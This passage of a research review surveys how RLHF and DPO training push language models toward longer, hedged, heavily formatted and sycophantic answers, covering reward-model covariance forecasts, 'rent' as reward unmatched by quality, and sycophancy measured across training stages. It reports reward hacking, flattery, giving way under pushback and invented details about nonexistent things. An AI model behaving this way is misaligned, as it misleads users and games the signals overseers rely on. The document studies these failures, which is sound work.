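Flattery is also difficult because the policy must detect the user's belief in the prompt. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, studied how the difficulty of detecting a feature affects whether GPT-2 relies on it. They rewarded the model for writing positive text when a prompt contained a target feature and negative text otherwise. At first, a misleading feature appeared in exactly the same prompts as the target, so the model could get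 full reward by relying on either one. It tended to rely on whichever was easier to detect from its internal representations. The researchers then added prompts in which the misleading feature appeared alone. These prompts had to make up only 1% of the training data to correct the model when the target was the choice between "film" and "movie", but 50% when the target was a count of spaces.

This somewhat supports the claim that flattery needs more training than padding. But Cruz and colleagues tested features of prompts, one pair at a time, and did not measure when behaviors appeared. The difficulty of inferring what a user believes may also matter less for current models, which are much better at it. A simpler reason for delay, which applies to models of any ability, is that many prompts may not reveal a belief. If only a tenth do, the covariance between agreement and reward, averaged over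 all prompts, is at most a tenth of what it would be if every prompt did.

### Testing the rule with edited reward models

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of the covariance rule. They started with a policy of 1.7 billion parameters that they had trained for 600 steps against a reward model with known biases. After this training, an average answer contained about 16.5 headers or bold phrases and 15.5 list markers, 39% of answers ended with a summary, and 3% ended with a list of external resources. The team used six versions of this policy, which they call parents, trained with different random seeds.

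They then trained edited versions of the reward model on the same pairs of answers, including pairs in which one answer was a copy of the other with a single feature deleted. By changing the labels on those pairs, they raised or lowered the reward for that feature. They made eight versions with different combinations of changes to the rewards for headers, list markers, summaries and resource lists, plus a control with no intended change. They trained each of the six parents against all nine reward models, for a total of 54 runs of 200 steps each.

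The team made every forecast before these runs began. They sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from each parent and scored the answers with the control and edited reward models. For each feature, they calculated its within-prompt covariance with the change in score. They also made an alternative forecast from how many points the reward model gave each feature, which they measured by deleting the feature and rescoring the answer. The alternative forecast accounted for how often the features occurred together, but it could include only effects that passed through the listed features.

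Answer length grew out of control in two of the eight edited versions. By step 200, 48% of answers under one and 30% under the other had reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, compared with 2–3% under the control. Both edits made summaries more valuable and headers less valuable, and neither was meant to reward length. The researchers excluded these two versions from the main analysis under a rule they had set in advance. The covariance forecast did about as well with them included.

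The remaining six versions gave 24 changes to predict, four features in each. For 20 of these changes, the covariance forecast predicted the same direction for all six parents. That direction was correct for 18 of the 20 by steps 20–30 and for all 20 by steps 160–200. The forecast also explained 82% of the late change in headers, list markers and length (95% interval 80–88%). The rival forecast got the same 20 directions right but explained only 50% of the change.

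| Feature | Late change explained by covariance | Late change explained by points per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three | 82% | 50% |

The covariance differs from a list of points per feature mostly because of length. When an edit raises the value of headers, long answers that contain headers also score higher. The covariance includes this effect, but the list does not. Length can therefore grow early even under a reward model that gives no direct bonus for it, which matters for the claim that length comes first.

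These percentages somewhat overstate what a developer could have known beforehand, because the team fitted one number per feature after the runs to convert covariances into sizes of change. In a stricter test, the researchers reused those numbers without refitting and switched three of the parents to better reward models. All three reward models had been trained on more data, and one also had a different base model. The covariance forecast got all seven consistent directions right and explained 66% of the change. When the researchers repeated the original experiment with GRPO on three parents, the forecast got all 22 consistent directions right and explained 75% of the change.

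The conversion numbers provide a rough check on the effect of rarity. They were 47 for headers, 41 for list markers and 49 for length, so these common features moved about equally far for a given covariance. For resource lists, which appeared in only 3% of answers, the number was 3.9, less than a tenth as large. Reflection AI's equation would lead us to expect a response this much weaker, even though the covariance already accounts for rarity once, through p(1 − p). However, one rare feature is weak evidence.

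Features also affected one another, and not always as their covariance implied. Headers and list markers tend to occur together, so raising the reward for either should have increased both. When the reward model rewarded headers more, list markers increased early in training. But when it rewarded list markers more, headers became less common. Both effects had faded by step 200. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in headers to overlap in the scoring. Deleting headers and bold lowered an answer's reward by 0.17 standard deviations, deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03, and deleting both lowered it by 0.49, so either kind of formatting alone preserved most of the reward. The worked example excludes this kind of overlap because its scores are additive.

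Another experiment varied the KL coefficient β from 0.0025 to 0.01. The initial response to an edit was about the same at every value, but with a smaller β the response lasted longer and went further. The order in which behaviors appear early in a run should therefore depend little on β. In an ideal policy, β determines the outcome, but it has little effect in the first few dozen steps of training.

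### Why early samples say little about late behavior

Wang and colleagues also tried to predict how much damage each edit would do. They define rent as the reward model's score minus a gold score, after putting both on a common scale, so rent measures reward that isn't matched by quality. Rent is a property of an answer, like length, so the covariance rule applies to it too.

The forecast worked well at first. Over steps 20–30, the predicted ranking of the six edits by rent had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. By steps 160–200 the correlation was −0.77, and the edits that had looked safest were mostly the worst. The actual ranking at step 25 had also reversed by step 200, so watching the start of training was not enough either. The late reversal recurred when the team equalized the spread of scores across reward models (−0.60) and when they used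 GRPO (−0.83). The forecasts for headers, lists and length held over the same 200 steps.

The late rise in rent therefore came from something else, since the combined effect of changes in all five tracked features didn't account for it. Nearly all of the increase came from falling gold scores, while the original reward model's scores barely moved. The team does not identify which new behavior was responsible. Rent rose most in the policies that had moved furthest from their starting points, as measured by KL divergence. That finding was exploratory, and a later experiment designed to test it found no reliable link between distance and loss of quality.

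Part of the explanation may be that the incentives changed as the policies moved. Policies moved furthest when an edit made headers less valuable, and they removed two to three times as many headers as forecast. In a follow-up, the team cut the value of headers and lists together, trained for 400 steps, and measured the covariance again on the new answers. With β at 0.02, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled. With β at 0.005, it had changed sign, so the same reward model now encouraged formatting relative to the control. With β at 0.00125, the policy added a little formatting for about 150 steps, and there was little sign of what would happen to length. It then rapidly removed formatting while its answers grew until every one reached the length limit.

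With the three better reward models, the ranking stayed the same from the early steps to step 200. A retrospective forecast for 13 reward changes from an earlier study, including length penalties, also ranked rent correctly through step 150. Wang and colleagues suggest that forecasts are most likely to fail after an edit that reduces the value of something the policy already produces in large amounts. The experiments used one small policy and did not measure flattery or broken text, so they cannot show when either would appear.

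Early samples can show which common behaviors will change first, and in these experiments the predicted directions held for 200 steps. Such samples are much less useful for predicting behaviors that become important only after the policy has changed. Each forecast used 3,200 answers from one parent, and a sample of that size has about a 0.3% chance of containing a one-in-a-million behavior. If the behavior is missing from the sample, its estimated covariance is zero, however highly the reward model would score it.

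A developer can partly get around this by writing examples of broken or flattering answers and scoring them with the reward model. The scores show how much the reward model overvalues each behavior, but not when the policy will start producing it. For the timing, Wang and colleagues recommend tracking KL divergence during the run and measuring the covariances again at later checkpoints.

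## Whether length, hedging and formatting come first

Practitioners describe answers first becoming longer and more hedged, then heavily formatted. Researchers have studied length much more than hedging or formatting, but most compared models only before and after training. Their results are therefore better evidence of how much length contributes than of when it starts to grow.

### How much of the reward comes from length

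*A Long Way to Go* used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models in three settings. The first used general questions that call for long answers, with preferences from human labelers. The second used technical questions, with forum upvotes standing in for preferences. The third used dialogues in which a language model wrote both the good answers and the deliberately unhelpful ones.

To separate length from other changes, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. Any gain within a band had to come from something other than length. They also ran a version with three times the KL coefficient, and another that replaced the reward model with a formula. The formula scored an answer only on how close its length came to a target above the starting average.

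| | General questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain explained by length | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| The same share with three times the KL coefficient | 85% | 44% | 81% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
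| Win rate, longest of 8 answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Length explained 98% of the gain on general questions and most of it in dialogue. It explained less on technical questions, where answers were already close to the length limit. The 98% figure is uncertain because few answers from before training were as long as those from after it, which left little to compare within each length band.

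If length grew before other features changed, it should explain more of the gain under the larger KL coefficient, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point. That happened only in dialogue. The study therefore shows that length was a large part of what PPO changed, but it doesn't show that length changed first.

In comparisons judged by language models simulating humans, the length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. Any bias these judges have toward long answers can't fully explain this result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer answers on general questions and in dialogue, with little or no improvement. Training on length without a KL penalty also helped less, with win rates of 53% and 51% in those two settings. The researchers suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the policy has to lengthen its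 answers by being more descriptive. If so, some of the early growth in length improves the answers and isn't length inflation.

The researchers also measured the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt, which is what matters for the covariance rule. It was 0.72 for general questions, 0.55 for technical questions and 0.67 for dialogue. Length was a much weaker signal in the preference data, where the longer answer won only 56% to 63% of comparisons. The reward models' predictions had low confidence on most comparisons. When confidence was high, the models mostly favored the longer answer, even when that was the wrong choice. When the researchers balanced the technical data by length, the correlation disappeared and PPO made answers shorter than before training.

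### Length is an easy change but not a necessary one

Direct preference optimization (DPO) provides better evidence that length comes first. It trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model, making preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable relative to the reference policy. A smaller β again lets the policy move further from the reference policy. The quantity β · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) serves as the reward, so researchers can calculate how much of it depends on length.

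In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β. They then tested how well the length of each policy's answers predicted the logarithm in that formula. Length explained more of the variation in the smallest model than in the other two, and more when the KL budget was small. They hypothesize that a policy relies on simple features when it has little capacity or little room to move.

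The result supports the common-order view, although length's share of the change can shrink while answers are still getting longer. Because the logarithm is summed over tokens, longer answers tend to have larger values even if the policy has learned nothing about length. But that effect should grow as the policy moves away from the reference, and the team found the opposite.

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues tested whether a policy can move far from the reference without lengthening its answers. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries and on dialogues. Preferred answers in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 38 tokens versus 35 for summaries and 80 versus 76 for dialogues. Yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long on average, and smaller values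 of β gave longer answers. The team then penalized length by replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y) − α·|y| in the formula for the ideal policy, where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. With this penalty, runs at small β had the same average length as unpenalized runs at β = 0.5, but higher KL divergence. Their win rates against the preferred answers in the data, as judged by GPT-4, were also higher, by close to 20% for dialogues and 15% for summaries. GPT-4 tends to favor long answers, but that can't explain a difference between runs with the same average length. Across all the runs, length and KL divergence were only weakly correlated.

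Over-optimization also doesn't depend on growth in length. Rafailov and colleagues applied the same penalty and found that quality still rose and then fell as the KL budget increased. At small budgets, the penalized policy won less often than the ordinary one, as we would expect if length is an easy way to win early on. However, GPT-4 was the judge here too, and it may have favored longer responses regardless of quality.

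Evidence from reinforcement learning also supports this. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained each of two policies against each of two reward models for 600 steps. The paper is earlier work from the team that forecast the effects of edited reward models. One policy and one reward model were built on Qwen, and the others on Llama. Answers grew in all four pairings, from about 220 tokens to between 308 and 847. But the Llama policy trained against the Qwen reward model reached only 308 tokens, even though it moved at least 179 nats from its starting point, while the Qwen policy trained against the Llama reward model reached 847 tokens and moved less than 120 nats.

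The team also tried a length penalty with the Qwen policy and Qwen reward model, which kept answers at 152 tokens, shorter than before training. With the penalty, 60% of the gain in the reward model's score had no matching gain in gold reward, compared with 41% without it. Judges preferred the trained policy to the starting model 60% of the time with the penalty and 67% without it. Blocking length inflation therefore did not prevent over-optimization, at least in the team's two runs.

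Writing longer answers is often the easiest way for a policy to raise its score, but other faults can appear without a stage of longer answers first. A steady rise in length is a useful warning for developers, but stable length is not evidence that a policy is free of other faults.

### Hedging

The evidence for early hedging is much weaker, partly because "hedging" can mean several behaviors. An answer can admit uncertainty, make only vague claims, or avoid the question, and reward models score these differently.

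Reward models usually give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested an open reward model on phrases that introduce answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty scored 0.82, and expressions of uncertainty such as "I think it's" scored −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and uncertain statements implies that people would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. As with length, the human preference in the model's training data was only slight, with expressions of uncertainty appearing in 4.5% of chosen answers and 5.0% of rejected ones.

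The team also compared GPT-3 and Llama 2 models from different stages of training, prompting them to state how certain they were. Models without RLHF expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, and RLHF models did the reverse. Some smaller models were exceptions, including the smallest Llama 2 chat model, which still expressed uncertainty more often. But the general trend is the opposite of what practitioners describe.

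Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader of a public ranking. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five tended to score the confident one higher, even though a wrong answer that admits doubt is less misleading. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports a similar bias toward answers followed by a high confidence rating. If these reward models are typical, admissions of uncertainty should become rarer as soon as training begins.

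Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied vagueness in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by rewriting answers to research questions so that they made many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. For example, such a rewrite replaces an explanation of how exercise lowers the risk of diabetes with a statement that it "supports health, and enhances well-being". The four reward models they tested preferred the vague version much more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The team did not train a policy against these reward models, but the scores suggest that answers could become vaguer even as they no longer express doubt.

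Avoiding the question can also increase reward. In the *Rent-Seeking* experiments, Wang and colleagues asked each policy 300 factual questions and another 300 about studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. An honest answer to a question in the second set would say that the model couldn't verify the item. The table compares the policies before and after training and gives the average length of their answers to ordinary prompts.

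| Policy | Reward model | Mean length (tokens) | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | About 220 | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 420 | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 847 | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Before training | About 220 | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 308 | 30% | 10% | 100% |
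| Llama | Llama | 553 | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Policies trained against the Llama reward model gave answers close to the long, hedged ones in the practitioners' account. They wrote much more and typically responded to factual questions by explaining how to look up the answer. Policies trained against the Qwen reward model answered almost everything and invented details more often than before. This difference fits the run-specific view, because the team had trained both reward models on comparisons from the same pool and matched their accuracy.

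The researchers tested these behaviors only before training and at step 600, so the results can't show whether evasion began before, during or after the growth in length. The studies of wording also lack measurements from successive checkpoints, so there is no good evidence that hedging regularly appears early. Models tend to state uncertainty less often, but they may become vaguer and more evasive if the reward model overvalues vague or evasive answers.

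### Formatting

Reward models often score formatted text higher, but not for every kind of formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) paired answers that contained a particular kind of formatting with copies that lacked it, and tested how often different evaluators preferred the formatted version. An evaluator that ignored formatting would choose it 50% of the time.

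| Evaluator | Bold | Lists | Links | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 87% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 51% | 27% | 55% |
| FsfairX | 96% | 69% | 65% | 15% |
| OffsetBias (FsfairX after training to reduce other biases) | 78% | 84% | 62% | 28% |

Training against ArmoRM would thus strongly reward a policy for using bold but barely reward it for using lists. A small amount of data can create such a preference. When Zhang and colleagues added comparisons favoring lists equal to 0.7% of the original data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%.

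The team then trained policies against several of these reward models. Lists became more common even with the reward model that had chosen them only 51% of the time, perhaps because they often occur in answers that score highly for other reasons, such as length. In a further experiment, the team used a reward model with a planted bias toward both bold and lists, and alternated between generating new answers and running DPO on them. After the first of three rounds, both were about as common as after ordinary DPO on three times as much data, and they continued to increase. Formatting can therefore increase early, but because the bias was planted, this experiment is weak evidence about whether formatting increases before length in ordinary training.

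Human preferences also give no obvious reason to expect formatting to lag behind length. In a sample of the data behind many open reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two answers was structured, people chose it 65.5% of the time. This is slightly more than the 56% to 63% for longer answers in *A Long Way to Go*. Length does have an advantage, because it differs in nearly every pair, while many pairs have the same kind of structure. On rewritten answers, the models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the structured version 89.5% of the time and the verbose version 60.1%. The reward models disagreed with people less about structure than about any other feature in the study, so people want some of the formatting that training adds.

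In the *Rent-Seeking* runs with the Qwen policy and Qwen reward model, formatting became excessive somewhere between steps 100 and 600. Wang and colleagues removed the formatting from each answer, scored it again, and calculated how much of the growth in rent, the reward unmatched by quality, disappeared. The share was −20% at step 100 and 35% at step 600. The negative figure means that removing the formatting increased rent, because formatting initially added more to the gold reward than to the reward model's score. Formatting itself could have begun to spread earlier. The paper plots the frequency of several behaviors over training but gives no onset step for headers, lists or closing summaries.

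At step 50 of the first of these runs, gold reward matched all but 7% of the gain in score, so most of the early changes, whatever they were, improved the answers. Many answers from the fully trained Qwen policies ended with a closing summary, but these summaries never became much of a problem by this measure. In most of the pairings, they added more to gold reward than to the reward model's score.

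Later measurements on those policies show that the excess came from the combination of headers, bold and lists. In Wang and colleagues' deletion test, removing headers and bold alone lowered gold reward by 0.31 standard deviations, more than it lowered the reward model's score. Removing lists as well lowered gold reward by only 0.22, less than half the drop in the reward model's score. Headers thus still raised gold reward in these answers, but the reward model scored heavy formatting as a whole too highly.

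Excess formatting also didn't follow length in every run. It accounted for 8% of the growth in rent when the Llama policy was trained against the Qwen reward model, but at most 4% for either policy with the Llama reward model. A policy trained against the Llama reward model wrote the longest answers, at 847 tokens, so it should have reached the formatting stage if that stage regularly came second.

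Other evidence suggests that formatting and length tend to grow together. In the later forecasting experiments, Wang and colleagues increased the reward for headers and list markers and measured how quickly the policy responded. At the usual β of 0.005, nearly two-thirds of the eventual change happened within 28 steps. When they switched to better reward models, both formatting and length increased. In a preliminary run, they raised the reward for closing summaries and lists of resources, and answers were 3.8 standard deviations longer by step 100. Rewarding structure can therefore increase length, which is the reverse of the proposed order. But all of these experiments started from heavily trained policies, so they show how the behaviors affect each other, not which one a fresh policy would adopt first.

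Public models show the same pattern on a coarser scale. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues examined Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 after fine-tuning on example answers, after DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The share of answers with formatting rose by 24, 23 and 15 percentage points during DPO and then stayed about the same. For OLMo 3, the share of answers that reached a limit of 1,024 tokens rose from 13% to 41% during DPO and was 38% after the final stage. Because length and formatting both increased during DPO, comparing whole stages can't show whether one increased shortly before the other.

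Formatting seems more likely to increase at the same time as length than after it, provided that the reward model favors both. It may appear to come later because formatting can increase for a while before it becomes excessive. In the Qwen runs, formatting still raised the gold models' scores more than the reward model's at step 100, so a search for harmful formatting would have found a later onset than a count of headers and lists. A fair test would count tokens, headers and list markers at every checkpoint from the start of training, and apply the same standard of harm to all three.

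## Where sycophancy falls in the sequence

The evidence does not support a fixed place for sycophancy in the sequence, although practitioners describe flattery and agreement with the user as appearing after long answers and heavy formatting. Open models are often sycophantic before preference training begins, and further optimization can increase or decrease it, depending on the prompt, the training data and the kind of sycophancy. No study appears to have compared when sycophancy and longer answers or heavier formatting appear in the same training run.

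Researchers use the word for several behaviors, which they test in different ways.

| Behavior | Typical test |
|---|---|
| Deference to a claim | The prompt suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is B"). Does the model adopt it? |
| Giving way under pushback | The model answers correctly and the user objects. Does the model drop its answer? |
| Opinion matching | The user describes their views and asks about a disputed question. Does the model take the user's side? |
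| Biased feedback | The user says they like a poem or an argument. Does the model's feedback become more positive? |
| Social flattery | The user asks for personal advice. Does the model validate them, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise? |

### Sycophancy before preference training

Perez and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of opinion matching, using prompts they wrote in which a user states a political, philosophical or research view and asks which of two positions the model supports. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) report in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that this work found large pretrained models already agreed with the user, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency.

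Yao and colleagues then tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models for deference to false claims. The checkpoints ranged from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to finished assistants. The team placed a sentence endorsing a wrong option before a multiple-choice question and measured how far it shifted the model's probabilities. Every base model shifted toward the claim, and shifted further when it came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training changed the size of the shifts but mostly kept their order. Across ten pairs of claims, five families and four datasets, the order within the pair was the same before and after training in 196 of 200 cases. Merely mentioning an option, without endorsing it, produced at least half the effect of the professor's claim, so some of the shift is not deference.

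*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) tracked three other kinds of sycophancy through the training of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

| Behavior | Model | Base model | After fine-tuning on example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way under pushback | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
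| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion matching | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social flattery | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Social flattery rose by 27 to 35 points during fine-tuning on example answers and hardly changed afterwards. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role, noting that the fine-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained models.

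That percentage is too high for opinion matching, because a model that sided with users only as often as chance would score 50. Counting only points above 50, OLMo 3 had about two-thirds of its final tilt toward users' opinions after fine-tuning. Its largest later rise, 11.7 points, came in the last stage, which follows preference training.

To look for a source in the training data, the team also identified a direction in each model's internal activations that corresponds to sycophancy and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Fine-tuning and preference data activated it about equally on average, but the fine-tuning stage used between 7 and 43 times as many examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were fine-tuning sets. However, stronger models that had already been through preference training wrote much of that fine-tuning data, so some of the sycophancy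 that appears to predate preference training may come from another laboratory's preference training.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, found that three fine-tuned models gave way under pushback 33% to 36% of the time before reinforcement learning. This high starting level weakens the argument that flattery must come late because it is rare. It doesn't settle when sycophancy begins to grow, because onset is measured from the reference policy, which is usually the fine-tuned model. The earlier worked example assumed that flattery started at 5% and reached half of all answers at λ = 2.94. With a starting share of 35% and the same one-point advantage, it would reach half at λ = 0.62, ahead of long answers at 0.85. The calculation with the higher share applies only to prompts where the user challenges the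 model or reveals a belief.

### Optimization can push it either way

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tracked sycophancy while optimizing against the reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2. They first used best-of-n with up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, a divergence of at most 2.5 nats. As n rose, the selected answers deferred less to users' beliefs about factual questions. They also showed less mimicry, in which a user credits a poem to the wrong poet and the model repeats the mistake.

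The researchers then measured sycophancy during Claude 2's own reinforcement learning. Mimicry and biased feedback both increased. The same reward model had reduced mimicry under one method but did not prevent it from increasing under another, although the starting models and training prompts also differed. Some sycophancy was present when reinforcement learning began. The paper reports no increase in deference to users' beliefs during this training, so different kinds of sycophancy may start to increase at different points in a single run, or not increase at all.

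The reward model had mixed effects because it partly rewarded well-developed answers, whichever side they took. In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and used the reward model to score answers that either corrected the user or agreed persuasively. It preferred persuasive agreement to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to persuasive agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions it preferred agreement 45% of the time.

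The reward model often had truthful answers to choose from. The team drew 4,096 answers per misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model's top choice was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* offers a way to reconcile these results by testing its covariance theorem on individual prompts. The researchers added a user's mistaken belief or an "Are you sure?" challenge to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, and the share was slightly larger for the challenges.

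They then ran best-of-n on an ordinary instruction-tuned model. As n grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favored agreement and less sycophantic on the rest. The team had sorted the prompts using answers from a different model, so the split did not come just from scoring the same samples twice. Whether sycophancy rises overall therefore depends partly on the mix of prompts in the test, and a flat average can hide a steady rise on a third of them. The mix of prompts could explain why Sharma and colleagues saw sycophancy fall under best-of-n.

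The researchers also found that, across all the prompts, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its fine-tuned starting point. Beigi and colleagues found a much larger increase after PPO against a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with the rate of giving way rising from 33–36% to 66–72% across all three models. Neither comparison shows when in the run the increase began.

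### Why the studies disagree about preference training

The sharpest conflict concerns the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that the model gave way under pushback 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% after DPO, with little change in the final stage. Yang and colleagues tested the same stages for what seems to be the same behavior and found a rise of only 3.3 points.

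The tests apply different amounts of pressure. Blank and colleagues used 11 short objections, such as "Are you sure?", on 1,000 questions that every model in the study had first answered correctly. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalate from a simple objection to arguments with citations. Under this pressure, the fine-tuned model gave way 60.5% of the time even before DPO, so DPO may have had less left to change.

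The strength of the objection also helps explain conflicting reports about base models. The base models that Yang and colleagues tested gave way at rates of 59% to 78%. Yao and colleagues used an objection with no argument, and most of the base models they could test kept all but their least certain answers. Every later checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, even when the two had started out equally certain. Deference to a claim in the prompt thus seems to come from pretraining, and giving way to an unsupported objection seems to come from later training.

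Sycophancy does not always come from preference training. In the Tülu 3 family, Yao and colleagues found the most capitulation right after fine-tuning on example answers, and DPO reduced it. In OLMo 2, capitulation grew at every stage. Blank and colleagues also measured a slight fall during Tülu 3's DPO stage, and their experiments suggest that the difference comes from who wrote the preference data.

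In about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the preferred answer comes from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected answer from a small one, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model gave way under pushback 22.5 times as often as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on those pairs alone, its sycophancy rate rose from 12% to 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell from 12% to 0.6%. Across 15 pairings of models as sources of preferred and rejected answers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

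Tülu 3's developers drew answers from a large pool of models and had GPT-4-class judges choose between them. Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models and retrained from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. Sycophancy then more than doubled during DPO instead of falling slightly. The same starting model can therefore become more or less sycophantic during DPO depending on the preference data, which fits the view that the order is specific to each run.

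Inspecting the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the OLMo 3 pairs were conversations with more than one turn, and the team found no example of a model abandoning a correct answer under pressure. Preferred answers endorsed the user's stance slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%). Anyone forecasting from how training rewarded agreement on those prompts would have expected almost no change. The rise came from some more diffuse difference between the two models' writing, and filtering out the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not remove it.

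Another source of disagreement is that most studies count changed answers. Yao and colleagues point out that an answer changes only if the user's claim shifts the model by more than its lead, which is how strongly it preferred its original answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a base model favors the right option by 1 nat and a claim shifts it by 2, so the answer changes. If post-training raises the lead to 5 nats and the shift to 3, the claim has more influence but the answer stays the same. In the team's tests, post-training multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20. A study that counts changed answers can therefore report less sycophancy even though the user's influence has grown.

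This protection largely disappears in conversation. When the user's claim came before the question, post-trained models switched to the wrong option on 12% to 52% of the questions they had known the answer to. When the same sentence came as a reply to their answer, they did so on 61% to 100%. An experimenter who used only the first format could miss most of the behavior.

### Growth within a run

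Nearly all of these comparisons are between a model before and after a whole stage of training. The best measurements from within a run come from Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using a language model as the judge. They did two runs for each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The judge's rubric emphasized the value in one run and its opposite in the other.

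The instructions for writing the rubrics didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the resulting rubrics rewarded it. The rubric for social harmony favored answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong. At several checkpoints, the team measured how often the policy failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. The table gives the average difference between the two kinds of run.

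| Training step | Extra inappropriate agreement when the rubric emphasizes the value (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

By step 250, the difference in sycophancy rate between policies trained with the value-emphasizing rubrics and those trained with their opposites had the same sign for all 20 values. It then grew fairly steadily, with no sign of a sudden rise at a later stage. The difference was still small at step 1,000, when the rate was 39.9% with the value-emphasizing rubrics, 36.9% with their opposites and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The team had also picked these values because judges that applied them tended to favor sycophantic answers, and 20 values picked at random produced differences in both directions. These figures compare trained policies with each other, so they do not show when sycophancy first rose above the starting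 model's level.

Blank and colleagues also provide less direct evidence about timing. They trained OLMo 3 on random subsets of the pairs from the two Qwen models. As the number of pairs increased, sycophancy rose along nearly the same curve as success at the training task, which is to rank preferred answers above rejected ones. About 75,000 pairs were enough to match the official model, which trained on 260,000. Sycophancy in these runs grew alongside the general effects of preference training, not after them. However, each point on the curve is the end of a separate run, so the curve may not match what happens during a single long run.

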